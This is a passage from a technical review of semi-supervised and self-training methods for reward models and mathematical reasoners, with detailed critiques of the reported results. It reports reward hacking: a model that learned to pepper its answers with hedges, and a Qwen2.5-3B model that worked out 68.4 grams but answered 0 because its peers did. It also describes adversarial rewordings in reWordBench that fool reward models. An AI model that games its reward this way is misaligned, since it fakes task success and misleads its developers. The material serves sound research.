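
Llama trained on a quarter of the labels, with no pseudo-labels, scored 83.72, about the same as SSRM's 84.19 with a sixteenth of the labels. The unlabelled pairs therefore substituted for roughly 131,000 labels. The size of the headline gain depends on the choice of a sixteenth. The researchers chose it because a quarter already brought Llama within 2.5 points of the fully labelled result, leaving little to improve.

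Part of the gain may come from longer training. The labelled-only Llama was trained once on 43,750 pairs, while the final round of SSRM used about 352,000. At 128 examples per update, that is at most 340 updates for the labelled-only model and at most 2,750 for the final round of SSRM. A useful control would have been a model trained on the labelled pairs for as many updates as SSRM, although repeating the pairs could make it overfit.

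Some of the hidden labels in the eight datasets came from people and others from a language model. HH-RLHF uses human judgements, SHP takes its preferences from Reddit votes, and UltraFeedback uses ratings by GPT-4. A single model probably judges more uniformly than a crowd of people, so its labels would be easier to recover from a small sample. The published averages do not show whether SSRM recovered the human labels as well as the machine ones.

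### How a preference for length gets past the threshold

A confidence threshold can strengthen a bias even if every pseudo-label it admits is correct. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for the better answer and 1.5 points for the longer one. If the better answer is also longer, it scores 2.5 points higher and the predicted probability is 0.92, so the pair passes the 0.8 threshold with the right label. If the better answer is shorter, the worse one scores 0.5 points higher. The predicted probability is then only 0.62, so the threshold discards the pair, leaving only pairs in which the longer answer is better.

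In the retained pairs, the longer answer now always wins, so a model trained on them can fit every label by picking the longer answer. The original labelled pairs still include counterexamples, but those pairs made up only 12% of the data in Llama's final round.

The results on Chat Hard, one of RewardBench's four categories, may show this effect. According to the researchers, the Chat category favours long answers and Chat Hard favours simpler ones, so a model that learns to prefer longer answers scores higher on Chat and lower on Chat Hard.

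| Model, accuracy on Chat Hard | Before this training | Labelled pairs only | After SSRM | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 50.00 | 35.96 | 35.65 | 37.50 |
| Llama3-8B | 53.29 | 40.79 | 59.21 | 65.35 |
| PairRM | 53.29 | – | 42.98 | – |

Gemma's score fell during the labelled step and stayed low even with all the labels, so pseudo-labels did not cause the drop, though they did not reverse it either. The evidence of harm is clearer for PairRM, a small reward model that already had preference training. It received no new labels, so its ten-point loss must come from self-training. Its overall average still rose from 58.03 to 70.12, mostly because its accuracy on safety questions more than doubled.

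Llama showed the opposite pattern, losing 12 points in the labelled step and gaining 18 from self-training, so a biased starting model does not always pass on its bias. The researchers attribute the difference to the larger model's capacity. They did not test the length explanation, which they could have done by comparing how often the longer answer won among the pseudo-labels and among the hidden true labels.

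### Labelling single answers

SSRM needs two answers to the same prompt. Datasets for supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model learns to imitate good answers, usually have only one per prompt. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) introduced SSPO, a method for such data.

SSPO trains no separate reward model. Like direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a language model straight from comparisons, it derives the reward from the model's own probabilities:

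r(x, y) = (β / |y|) × log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the language model's probability of answer y given prompt x, |y| is the answer's length in tokens, and β is a constant set to 10. The reward is therefore proportional to the average log-probability per token. For a labelled pair, SSPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss with a margin of 2 between the winner's reward and the loser's.

A single answer has no opponent, so SSPO compares it with an imaginary one whose reward is exactly δ. Answers scoring above δ count as winners and the rest as losers. With σ for the logistic function, the loss is −log σ(r − δ) for a pseudo-winner and −log σ(δ − r) for a pseudo-loser. The best threshold minimises the share of wrong labels:

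R(δ) = P(win) × P(r < δ | win) + P(lose) × P(r > δ | lose)

Labelling single answers as winners or losers is harder than ranking pairs. Suppose the rewards of winners and losers follow normal distributions with means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1. If rewards within a pair are independent, the loser outscores the winner in 8% of pairs, but the best threshold, 0, mislabels 16% of single answers.

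Lee and colleagues prove that a threshold can separate all the labelled winners from all the labelled losers with high probability. The theorem assumes that both sets of rewards are independent samples from distributions with thin tails (sub-Gaussian ones), and that winners have the higher mean. If δ lies t₁ above the losers' mean μ_l and t₂ below the winners' mean μ_w, it separates the n labelled pairs with a probability of at least 1 − α whenever

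n × [exp(−t₁² / 2σ_l²) + exp(−t₂² / 2σ_w²)] ≤ α

where σ_l and σ_w measure the spread of the two distributions.

The condition is hard to meet. With 611 labelled pairs, equal spreads and α = 0.05, the two means must be nine standard deviations apart, and with ten times as many pairs they must be ten apart. A model that separated winners from losers this well would have almost nothing left to learn about them. The theorem also covers only the labelled answers, and the unpaired ones may have quite different rewards. Lee and colleagues themselves call the theorem a conceptual foundation.

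In practice, SSPO estimates the two distributions from each batch of labelled pairs and picks the δ with the lowest estimated error. It then updates a running average of δ, with a weight of 0.95 on the old value. This is averaging over time, as in temporal ensembling, but it smooths one threshold instead of the prediction for each example. The full objective is

L = γ × loss on labelled pairs + (1 − γ) × loss on single answers

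The weight γ starts at 1 and decays during training, so the pseudo-labels come in gradually, like the consistency penalty in the Π-model.

SSPO labels every answer, without confidence masking. The gradient that raises a pseudo-winner's reward is proportional to σ(δ − r), which is 0.5 at the threshold and 0.05 when the reward is 3 points above it. The least certain labels therefore have the strongest effect on the model.

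### One per cent of UltraFeedback

Lee and colleagues used 611 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback (1% of the dataset) and 20,786 single answers from UltraChat, a collection of machine-written conversations. They measured how often GPT-4 Turbo chose the trained model's answers over reference answers, with a correction for length.

Starting from the language model Mistral-7B, SSPO reached a win rate of 26.7%. The best competing method reached 18.2% with the same labels and 19.1% with ten times as many. SSPO's lead over methods with ten times as many labels did not carry over to Llama3-8B, where SSPO reached about 15% with 1% of the labels and KTO, a competing method, reached 16.7% with 10%.

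Most of these competitors did not train on UltraChat. For a fairer comparison, Lee and colleagues combined DPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the same UltraChat answers, treating all of them as good examples.

| Method, Mistral-7B | Win rate with 1% of labels | Win rate with 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.0% | 18.0% |
| DPO plus fine-tuning on UltraChat | 26.5% | 29.5% |
| SSPO | 26.7% | 30.0% |

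Simple imitation accounts for 9.5 points of SSPO's 9.7-point lead over DPO with 1% of the labels. DPO with fine-tuning also beats every competitor that had ten times as many labels. By these figures, at most half a point of SSPO's lead can come from telling better answers from worse ones, though Lee and colleagues conclude that this is the source of its advantage.

When asked how to sew on a button, the SSPO model gives numbered steps and a list of supplies, much like an UltraChat answer to the same question. This example from the SSPO paper fits the simpler explanation that the model copied the format, which doesn't require distinguishing winning answers from losing ones.

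The experiment also uses little human preference data. GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback and GPT-4 Turbo judged the results, so the win rate mostly measures agreement with OpenAI's models. It remains untested whether 611 human comparisons would be as useful.

A toy experiment suggests how self-training can reinforce an existing tendency. It used SSPO to train GPT-2 to prefer the shortest of ten words to the longest, with ten labelled pairs and 1,000 unpaired examples. When half the labels were swapped, which on average leaves no information about the rule, SSPO still reached 75.7% accuracy. GPT-2 may have assigned higher probability to short words from the start, in which case the pseudo-labels would have strengthened a preference that happened to be right. With 100 pairs, half of them with swapped labels, accuracy was only 56.3%.

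### Making scores comparable across prompts

A single threshold works only if scores are comparable across prompts, which comparisons alone do not guarantee. *PerSPL* gives an example in which the better and worse answers score 101 and 100 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but any threshold between 1 and 100 labels both answers to the first prompt as winners and both answers to the second as losers.

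SSPO's rewards have a fixed scale, but they still depend on the prompt. If a model gives each token of a factual answer a probability of 0.9, the reward is −1.1. A good poem is much less predictable, so its tokens might have an average probability of 0.3, which gives a reward of −12. Using the same threshold for all prompts would tend to favour predictable answers, whatever their quality.

PerSPL deals with this by adding a penalty on the midpoint of each labelled pair:

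L_reg = average of [(r⁺ + r⁻) / 2]²

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. In the example, perfect centring turns both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5, and a threshold of 0 then labels all four answers correctly. The researchers also prove that the average loss for comparing a winner from one pair with a loser from another is at most the ordinary pair loss plus a quarter of the variance of the midpoints. If the midpoints have a standard deviation of 1, mixing prompts can add at most 0.25 to the loss.

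Centring assumes that the average quality of the two answers is the same for every prompt, so the better of two terrible answers gets the same target as the better of two excellent ones. A pseudo-label of "winner" therefore means that an answer would probably beat a typical alternative to the same prompt, but gives little information about whether the answer is good.

PerSPL is designed to learn the preferences of individual users who have each made only a few dozen comparisons. For each user, it fits a rising curve that converts an answer's score into the probability that the user would choose that answer. An answer becomes a pseudo-winner for that user if the probability is above a threshold, set between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the dataset, and a pseudo-loser if it is below one minus the threshold. The method skips answers in between. The same answer can be a pseudo-winner for one user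 and a pseudo-loser for another. The method then retrains the model from scratch on both kinds of label.

The researchers tested centring and unpaired answers separately. The table gives accuracy on held-out comparisons by users whose labels were used in the main training.

| Dataset | Labels only | Centring only | Unpaired answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, similar users | 70.9% | 70.9% | 66.5% | 71.6% |
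| HelpSteer2, more varied users | 65.4% | 65.5% | 62.5% | 66.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 100 labels per user | 69.5% | 69.4% | 63.7% | 70.7% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 labels per user | 69.0% | 69.1% | 62.5% | 70.9% |

The unpaired answers raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points with centring but lowered it by 3 to 6.5 points without it. Centring made no difference by itself, which suggests it works by improving the pseudo-labels. Longer training is unlikely to explain the gains, because every round starts from scratch and lasts the same number of epochs. For new users, who provided a smaller set of comparisons after the main training, the unpaired answers added 0 to 0.6 points.

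The Reddit verdicts and HelpSteer2's ratings both come from real people, but the researchers simulated HelpSteer2's users by weighting qualities such as correctness and length differently. In both cases the model used the internal representations of Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with extensive preference training, so labels were scarce only for the personal part of the task.

The gain also depended on where the unpaired answers came from. In a test with simulated users and 20% of the labels reversed, accuracy was 81.5% with labels alone. Adding unpaired answers raised it by 3.2 points when they came from the same six language models as the labelled answers, but by only 0.7 points when they came from two other models.

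The confidence threshold mattered less than it does for FixMatch. On the more varied HelpSteer2 users, labelling almost every answer lowered the score by only 0.2 points compared with the usual threshold. The researchers acknowledge that filtering could over-represent easy kinds of answer, and that they did not check pseudo-label accuracy for separate groups.

### Adding grades to comparisons

Another way to make scores comparable is to have annotators grade each answer as good, normal or bad. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) combines these grades with comparisons. Its model gives each answer a probability for every score from 1 to 9. To predict the preference for answer A over answer B, it computes the probability that a score drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. Training on graded pairs moves good answers towards scores of 7 to 9, normal ones towards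 4 to 6 and bad ones towards 1 to 3.

In a test they call semi-supervised, the researchers trained on 31,000 labelled pairs of role-playing answers, then added 31,000 unlabelled pairs on general subjects. The figures are averages of four accuracy measures on role-playing questions.

| Method, Qwen2.5-7B | Role-playing pairs only | With general pairs added |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
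| Ordinal model without grades | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Ordinal model with grades | 65.4 | 70.2 |

The added pairs lacked grades, but they had labels showing which answer was better. The test therefore measures the benefit of twice as many preference labels from a second source. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model gained 2.8 points from the added pairs, more than half of the 4.8 points the graded model gained. The remaining two points may come from combining the two kinds of label, but the test provides no evidence about pairs that nobody has judged.

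The source of the grades seems to matter too. On general data, where a language model assigned the grades and people made simple corrections, grading raised scores on some benchmarks and lowered them on others. The researchers suspect that noise in the model's grades caused the mixed results.

### Discarding conflicting verdicts

Semi-supervised methods can also replace human labels that look unreliable. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to image generators in *Learning from Noisy Preferences*. People comparing two generated images may find one more beautiful and the other closer to the prompt, but the dataset records only an overall winner. Liu and colleagues prove that such labels push the model in conflicting directions.

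Semi-DPO uses a committee of existing reward models to find pairs on which the criteria agree. It trains a generator on these pairs with their human labels and treats the conflicting pairs as unlabelled. The generator then assigns pseudo-labels to the conflicting pairs and is trained again. Most of the improvement came within two rounds.

The hidden labels here are human judgments, and some of the pseudo-labels reverse them. This helps if the person judged carelessly. But when someone chooses the plainer image because it matches the prompt better, that choice is evidence of how they weigh appearance against matching the prompt. Pairs on which all the criteria agree don't provide this evidence. The generator's handling of conflicting pairs therefore depends on whatever weighting it learned from the easy ones, so a bias shared by the committee could spread to all the hard pairs.

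The evaluation would probably not expose such a bias. Liu and colleagues found that a larger committee gave better results: the score from ImageReward, an automatic judge, rose from 0.417 with two committee members to 0.563 with five. But two of the four judges in this comparison, ImageReward and PickScore, were also among the five committee members. Scores from MPS, a judge outside the committee, also rose as the committee grew, from 10.399 to 10.554, so this overlap does not explain all of the improvement.

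## Training reward models to score paraphrases alike

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of the same name to measure how easily a change of wording alters a reward model's choice. They then added a consistency penalty to a language-model reward model, using paraphrases much as UDA uses back-translation.

### How rewording affects accuracy

The benchmark applies 28 kinds of change to pairs from RewardBench, and none of these changes should affect which answer is better. The table shows the accuracy of two reward models, each with eight billion parameters, before and after five of the changes, where guessing would give 50%.

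| Change | Skywork-Reward | URM |
|---|---|---|
| A language model paraphrases the prompt and both answers | 91% → 75% | 85% → 73% |
| The better answer also appears above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91% → 82% | 87% → 44% |
| The right and wrong answers to a maths problem swap formats | 95% → 73% | 98% → 91% |
| Each line of the correct program gets the comment "bad", and each line of the faulty one "good" | 93% → 22% | 86% → 15% |
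| Each line of both programs gets the comment "bad" | 93% → 93% | 86% → 89% |

In RewardBench's maths problems, the correct answer always has its result in a box and the wrong one always has it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the formats lowered the scores of correct answers and raised those of wrong ones, so part of the reward models' high accuracy on these problems came from recognising the format.

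The comments did little harm when both programs had the same comment. The models failed when the comments contradicted the code, but only someone who already knows the right answer could make that change. Random typos usually lowered accuracy by ten points or less, and quotation marks around the text barely lowered it. Still, Wu and colleagues report that the most accurate of seven scoring models on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

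Some of the lost accuracy comes from flaws in the changes made to the text. One change converts the text to speech and back, which in the paper's example turns the correct answer "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark". A careful judge might well give the altered answer a lower score. The researchers acknowledge that such changes do not always preserve the meaning.

### A penalty on differences in score

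To make a reward model more robust, Wu and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2, in which people have rated individual answers. They had the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrase every answer y into a second version ỹ. With r for the reward model's score, x for the prompt and s for the human rating, the loss is

L = average of (r(x, y) − s)² + α × (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The first term is ordinary regression. The second is a consistency penalty like the Π-model's, with a paraphrase in place of a second random pass. It compares scores rather than preferences, so it also applies when a rewording shifts both answers' scores equally. The researchers set α to 10 in their main experiments.

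The penalty doesn't contain s, so a developer could apply it to answers that nobody has rated. Wu and colleagues applied it only to rated answers, so their experiment shows what consistency adds to rated data but not how much unrated answers would add.

They compared this with ordinary data augmentation, which gives the paraphrase the same rating as the original and trains on both. The two methods are closer than they look. If a and b are the scores of the original and the paraphrase, and m is their average, the augmentation loss is

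(a − s)² + (b − s)² = 2(m − s)² + ½(a − b)²

Augmentation thus already includes a consistency penalty, with a weight of ½ instead of 10. If the rating is 3 and the scores are 3.4 and 2.6, the disagreement adds 0.32 to the augmentation loss and 6.4 to the regularised loss.

### More robust, less accurate on the originals

The table shows accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs, then on the altered ones, with the drop in brackets.

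| Category | Standard training | Augmentation | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% (15.3) | 93.0% → 80.8% (12.2) | 90.5% → 82.6% (7.9) |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% (16.6) | 67.5% → 54.6% (12.9) | 66.4% → 57.7% (8.7) |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% (9.2) | 79.8% → 72.6% (7.2) | 78.9% → 73.1% (5.8) |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% (20.7) | 85.2% → 67.0% (18.2) | 84.9% → 69.1% (15.8) |

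The penalty gives the smallest drop in accuracy in every category, but a drop can shrink because the model does better on altered pairs or because it does worse on the originals. On Chat, the drop is 7.4 points smaller than with standard training, with 4.3 points coming from higher accuracy on altered pairs and 3.1 from lower accuracy on the originals. On Chat Hard, slightly more than half of the reduction comes from lower accuracy on the originals. On Safety, all of it does, and the standard model is more accurate even on altered pairs. The researchers suggest this is because HelpSteer2 contains no examples specifically about safety, but it contains none specifically about code or arithmetic either, and the penalty helped there.

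Training on paraphrases also helped with changes that were not in the training data. Averaged over all changes except paraphrasing, the drop in accuracy shrank from 15.9 to 8.3 points on Chat and from 17.1 to 8.9 on Chat Hard. When the better answer appeared above the prompt, the standard model's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 28.2%. Accuracy fell from 82.6% to 65.8% with α at 10, and from 80.2% to 72.0% with α at 20.

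On Chat Hard, however, the drop caused by paraphrases themselves only shrank from 6.6 to 6.4 points, perhaps because the benchmark also paraphrases the prompt, while training paraphrased only the answers. The penalty may also work more by reducing the model's general reliance on surface details than by teaching it which texts mean the same thing.

### Choosing answers with the new model

Reward models are mainly useful for producing better answers, so Wu and colleagues also tested whether regularisation helped with this. A language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and the standard and regularised reward models each selected the answer they scored highest. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the language model on each reward model's selections and compared the two copies. Two other language models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged the results.

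The regularised model won in every setting, on up to 59% of prompts. All the judges were language models, which tend to favour longer answers, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only answers within three tokens of each other in length. The win rates in three settings were then 58%, 57% and 52% with Llama as judge, but 50%, 54% and 47% with Qwen. Each figure comes from 100 to 250 comparisons, so the margin of error is six to ten points. Llama also wrote the training paraphrases, which makes Qwen the more independent judge, and the Qwen results show no clear advantage for the regularised model when the answers are similar in length.

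### Constant and shrunken rewards

Like other consistency penalties, this one is zero when the model gives every answer the same score, but the regression term in Wu and colleagues' method rules out that solution. If half the answers are rated 1 and half are rated 3, the best constant score is 2, which leaves a squared error of 1 on every answer. In general, a constant score cannot bring the mean squared error below the variance of the ratings.

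The scores can still shrink part of the way towards their average. Let V be the variance of the ratings, and suppose a model that matches them exactly has an average squared difference of D between originals and paraphrases. If the model multiplies every score's distance from the average by c, the loss becomes

(1 − c)² × V + α × c² × D

This is lowest at c = V / (V + αD). With α at 10, the best c is 0.91 if D is 1% of V, and 0.5 if D is 10% of V. A network can also reduce D by learning to treat paraphrases alike, which is the purpose of the penalty, but shrinking the scores is an easier way to reduce the loss.

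With the Bradley-Terry loss, no rating fixes the scale. Multiplying all rewards by c multiplies the paraphrase penalty by c², so halving them cuts it to a quarter, and the ranking of the answers stays the same. Only the preference loss resists. Suppose the better answer in a labelled pair leads by 2 points and the penalty averages 0.25 before weighting. With α at 10, the total loss is

log(1 + exp(−2c)) + 2.5c²

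At full scale (c = 1), the total loss is 2.63. With constant rewards (c = 0) it is 0.69, so complete collapse would lower the loss. The minimum is 0.61, with the rewards at about a sixth of their original size. The model does not collapse completely because, near c = 0, the penalty is almost flat while the preference loss still falls as c grows, provided the model ranks the labelled pairs correctly on average.

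Such shrinkage does not affect accuracy figures or which of 64 answers a reward model picks as best. It can matter in reinforcement learning, where developers usually penalise the language model for moving far from its starting point. If rewards shrink to a sixth, that penalty becomes six times as large relative to the rewards, unless the algorithm rescales them. Shrinkage also affects self-training, since fewer pairs would have a reward gap large enough to pass a confidence threshold. Dividing the consistency penalty by the variance of the scores would remove the incentive to shrink rewards, because shrinking them reduces both by the same factor.

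But limiting the scale somewhat may be useful. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) attribute over-optimisation in Bradley-Terry reward models mainly to excessive variation in the size of the models' internal vectors, which can also produce extreme rewards.

### When a paraphrase deserves a different score

A paraphrase can closely resemble the original answer but deserve a different score. If an answer calls a drug "usually safe with alcohol", a paraphrase that drops "usually" gives worse advice. A blunt rewording of a condolence letter may keep every fact and still be a worse letter, and a paraphrase of a poem can lose nearly everything that made it good.

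Wu and colleagues note that putting quotation marks around an answer could justify a lower score, so their benchmark mainly checks whether the ranking changes when both answers get the same treatment. Their training penalty makes no allowance for justified changes in score. They told the paraphrasing model to keep the style and meaning, but checked only a small number of the paraphrases by hand.

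At the strength they used, the penalty outweighs even an explicit rating. If someone rates a paraphrase one point below the original, and training uses both ratings and a penalty with α at 10, the loss for these two answers is lowest when their scores differ by only 1/21, or about 0.05 points. In the experiment, the paraphrase had no rating of its own, so nothing in the loss for that answer favoured any difference in scores.

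One remedy is to apply the penalty to only some of the scores. HelpSteer2 contains ratings of five qualities for each answer, so a developer could penalize changes in the correctness score between paraphrases but not changes in the style scores.

### Training on changes that matter

A reward model should ignore some differences and respond to others. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, trained for both with a method called Crome:

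1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse. The original and the rewrite form a new pair with a known winner.
3. The method takes pairs of answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is of any use there, so the pair counts as a tie.
4. A reward model trained on the original data checks the new pairs, and Crome keeps those on which it is wrong or unsure.

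Pairs with a winner use the Bradley-Terry loss. For a tie with a reward gap of Δ, the loss is

−½ × [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where σ is the logistic function. For small gaps this is about 0.69 + Δ²/8, so it is another squared consistency penalty, and constant rewards satisfy it too. The pairs from step 2 work against such a collapse, because they require a clear gap between answers that are otherwise similar.

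The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for reward models based on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that also adds comparisons with answers to other prompts.

| Model and category | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, Chat Hard | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Bradley-Terry, Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Direct comparison of two answers, average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

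Crome also did better on 21 of 23 changes from reWordBench when the model compared two answers directly. Much of that lead reflects higher overall accuracy, since Crome lost nearly as much of its accuracy between the original and altered pairs as RRM did (19.8% against 21.5%). When each model chose the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice on 45% of prompts and the ordinary model's on 22%, with ties on the rest.

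Srivastava and colleagues found that adding any of the kinds of tie they tried, including ties between paraphrases, gave higher accuracy than training on the improved and worsened answers alone. Ties made by pairing answers with unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. This is a little surprising, since a model could learn to score off-topic answers equally and still give longer answers higher scores when they are relevant. On reWordBench, the best ties came from rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping its own style. The researchers are wary of paraphrases because a rewrite can accidentally change the content, and its changes of style may not resemble those found in the answers a reward model scores in use.

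The comparison does not separate the value of the method from that of Gemini's judgement, which supplied many new labels that ordinary training lacked. When the smaller Gemma-3-27B did the rewriting, Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points. Gemma-3-27B is still three times the size of the model it helped to train.

### Using rewrites without a penalty

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the incentive to shrink rewards by using rewrites only to weight each labelled pair. It rewrites the preferred answer using simple rules that change its formatting, wordiness or tone. If the rewrite changes the reward gap a lot or reverses the preference, the original pair gets a lower weight in the Bradley-Terry loss, down to a minimum of 0.1.

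With a four-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the hard part of the benchmark RM-Bench, where style is a poor guide to quality, rose from 41.3% to 50.0%. Accuracy on the easy part barely changed (91.3% and 91.1%). With eight billion parameters, the gain on the hard part was 4.6 points. The weights have to be updated as the model trains. When the researchers computed them only once, before training, accuracy on the hard part fell to 38.5%. The rewrites can still remove useful information by accident, but this lowers the weight on a valid comparison rather than teaching the model that the two texts are equally good.

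Another option is to search for the rewrites that the reward model handles worst, as virtual adversarial training does for images. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang use the reward model to guide the generation of answers that it scores wrongly even though their quality has not changed. They then fine-tune the reward model on a small number of these failures.

### Different answers of equal quality

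Two answers can deserve the same score without being paraphrases. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a prompt that asks for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. A reward model from the Skywork family gave Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, a score of −1.3. It gave Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3, lower than the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, who won nothing that year.

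A reward model's discriminative ability is the share of answer pairs of unequal quality in which it gives the better answer a clearly higher score. Its specificity is the share of pairs of equal quality in which it gives both answers about the same score. A model that gives every answer the same score has perfect specificity but no discriminative ability. The Skywork model scored 99.2% on discriminative ability but only 42.4% on specificity, and three other reward models had specificities between 35% and 45%.

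Their remedy needs no further training. It runs the reward model several times with dropout, as in the method of Sajjadi and colleagues, but uses the variation between passes to estimate each score's uncertainty. It then groups answers whose scores are probably close together and gives every answer in a group the same whole-number reward. This raised the Skywork model's specificity to 52.5% and lowered its discriminative ability to 97.4%. The trade-off was much steeper for a model called GRM, whose specificity rose from 41.4% to 78.5% while its discriminative ability fell from 97.0% to 82.6%.

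Grouping can also limit the damage from a reward model's preference for style. The researchers trained a reward model on a mixture in which 80% of the pairs differed in correctness and 20% differed only in how cautiously the answer was worded. A language model trained on the raw scores learned to add words such as "possibly" throughout its answers and eventually became less accurate. One trained on grouped scores hedged less and stayed accurate.

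With four real reward models, grouping improved the trained language model by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons. Viswanathan and colleagues count no significant losses, but in one setting average accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 51.6% to 33.4%, because one of three runs learned to answer the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. This drop did not count as significant because results varied so much between runs. The same failure occurred in some runs with raw scores.

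## Rewards drawn from a model's own agreement

Wu and colleagues used consistency to adjust rewards that came from human ratings. Other researchers use agreement among a language model's own outputs as the reward itself. Most of them work on mathematics, where the missing label is a correct answer, but some have also applied the idea to human preferences.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems usually needs an answer key. The language model writes several solutions, a program compares each final answer with the key, and training makes the correct solutions more probable. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) replaces the key with a vote, in a method called self-rewarded training (SRT):

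1. Sample several solutions to a problem.
2. Take the most common final answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every solution that ends in this answer and 0 to the rest.
4. Update the model, then take new votes from the updated model.

The method can work because a vote is often more accurate than a single solution. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to each of ten problems. On seven problems, five of the eight solutions are correct. On the other three, five solutions share a wrong answer and one is correct. A single solution is correct 47.5% of the time, but the vote is correct on 70% of the problems.

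| State of the model | Average reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.625 | 47.5% |
| Unanimous on each problem's first majority answer | 1 | 70% |
| Answers "0" to every problem | 1 | 0% |

Training towards the second row raises accuracy, although on three problems it removes the occasional correct solution. The last row earns just as much reward as the second. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on a single problem, training on this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

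Majority voting is self-training with the majority answer as the pseudo-label. It has no invariance term, because the model generates all the solutions from the same wording of the question.

Most of this work uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each solution's reward with the others in its group:

A_i = (r_i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

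If five of eight solutions match the majority vote, training makes each of those five more likely, with an advantage of A = 0.77, and each of the other three less likely, with A = −1.29. If all eight agree, every A is zero, so a unanimous wrong answer produces no signal that could correct it.

The case in the last row of the table does occur in practice. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, after 846 training steps on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly worked out that this takes 68.4 grams of sugar and then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a mechanics problem. Both solutions earned the full reward because every other solution to the same problem also ended in 0.

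### Labels from a rephrased question or a slower model

In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this collapse by taking the pseudo-label from a source other than the solutions being rewarded. They tested two sources, which correspond to data augmentation and to averaging over training.

In the first version, another language model rephrases every question, and the model being trained answers each wording eight times. The majority answer to the rephrased question becomes the pseudo-label for solutions to the original, and vice versa. If most solutions to the original give 12 but most solutions to the rephrasing give 15, a solution to the original earns a reward only if it gives 15. Answers that depend on the wording earn less, but a model that answers 0 to everything still earns the full reward.

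The second version takes its labels from the votes of an averaged teacher, as in Mean Teacher. The averaging constant α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training, so the teacher changes more and more slowly. After 300 steps, the starting model would still make up a little under a quarter of the teacher's weights. If the student starts to answer 0 to everything, the teacher's votes do not change immediately, so the student loses reward. A third version combines the first two, using the teacher's answers to each wording as labels for the other.

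The researchers trained on two sets of problems without their answer keys, MATH (7,500 problems) and DAPO-14k (about 14,100). The three baselines, majority voting and two methods that reward a model for being confident, collapsed on both sets. With majority voting, solutions became very short, and with one of the confidence rewards, the model repeated a few tokens until it hit the length limit. The rephrasing version was stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because MATH questions are easier to rephrase in varied ways. The teacher version was stable on both sets.

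The table gives accuracy averaged over four mathematics benchmarks (MATH500, GSM8K, AMC and AIME24).

| Training set and model | Before training | Answer key | Majority vote | Rephrasing | Averaged teacher | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Qwen3-8B | 31.2 | 60.3 | 58.6 | 60.3 | 60.3 | 59.9 |
| MATH, Qwen3-4B | 30.8 | 58.6 | 55.7 | 57.5 | 56.2 | 57.7 |
| MATH, Llama-3.2-3B | 29.8 | 39.7 | 38.8 | 40.9 | 40.6 | 41.8 |
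| DAPO-14k, Qwen3-8B | 31.2 | 65.0 | 57.9 | 57.4 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| DAPO-14k, Qwen3-4B | 30.8 | 60.6 | 46.9 | 51.0 | 58.1 | 58.4 |
| DAPO-14k, Llama-3.2-3B | 29.8 | 40.7 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 39.0 | 38.9 |

On MATH, majority voting came within three points of training with the answer key, which left little room for improvement. On DAPO-14k, the averaged teacher beat majority voting by 3 to 11 points but stayed 2 to 4 points below training with the answer key. The majority-vote scores are probably from before the worst of the collapse, since the accuracy of that method's pseudo-labels fell almost to zero in one comparison and no score in the table is that low.

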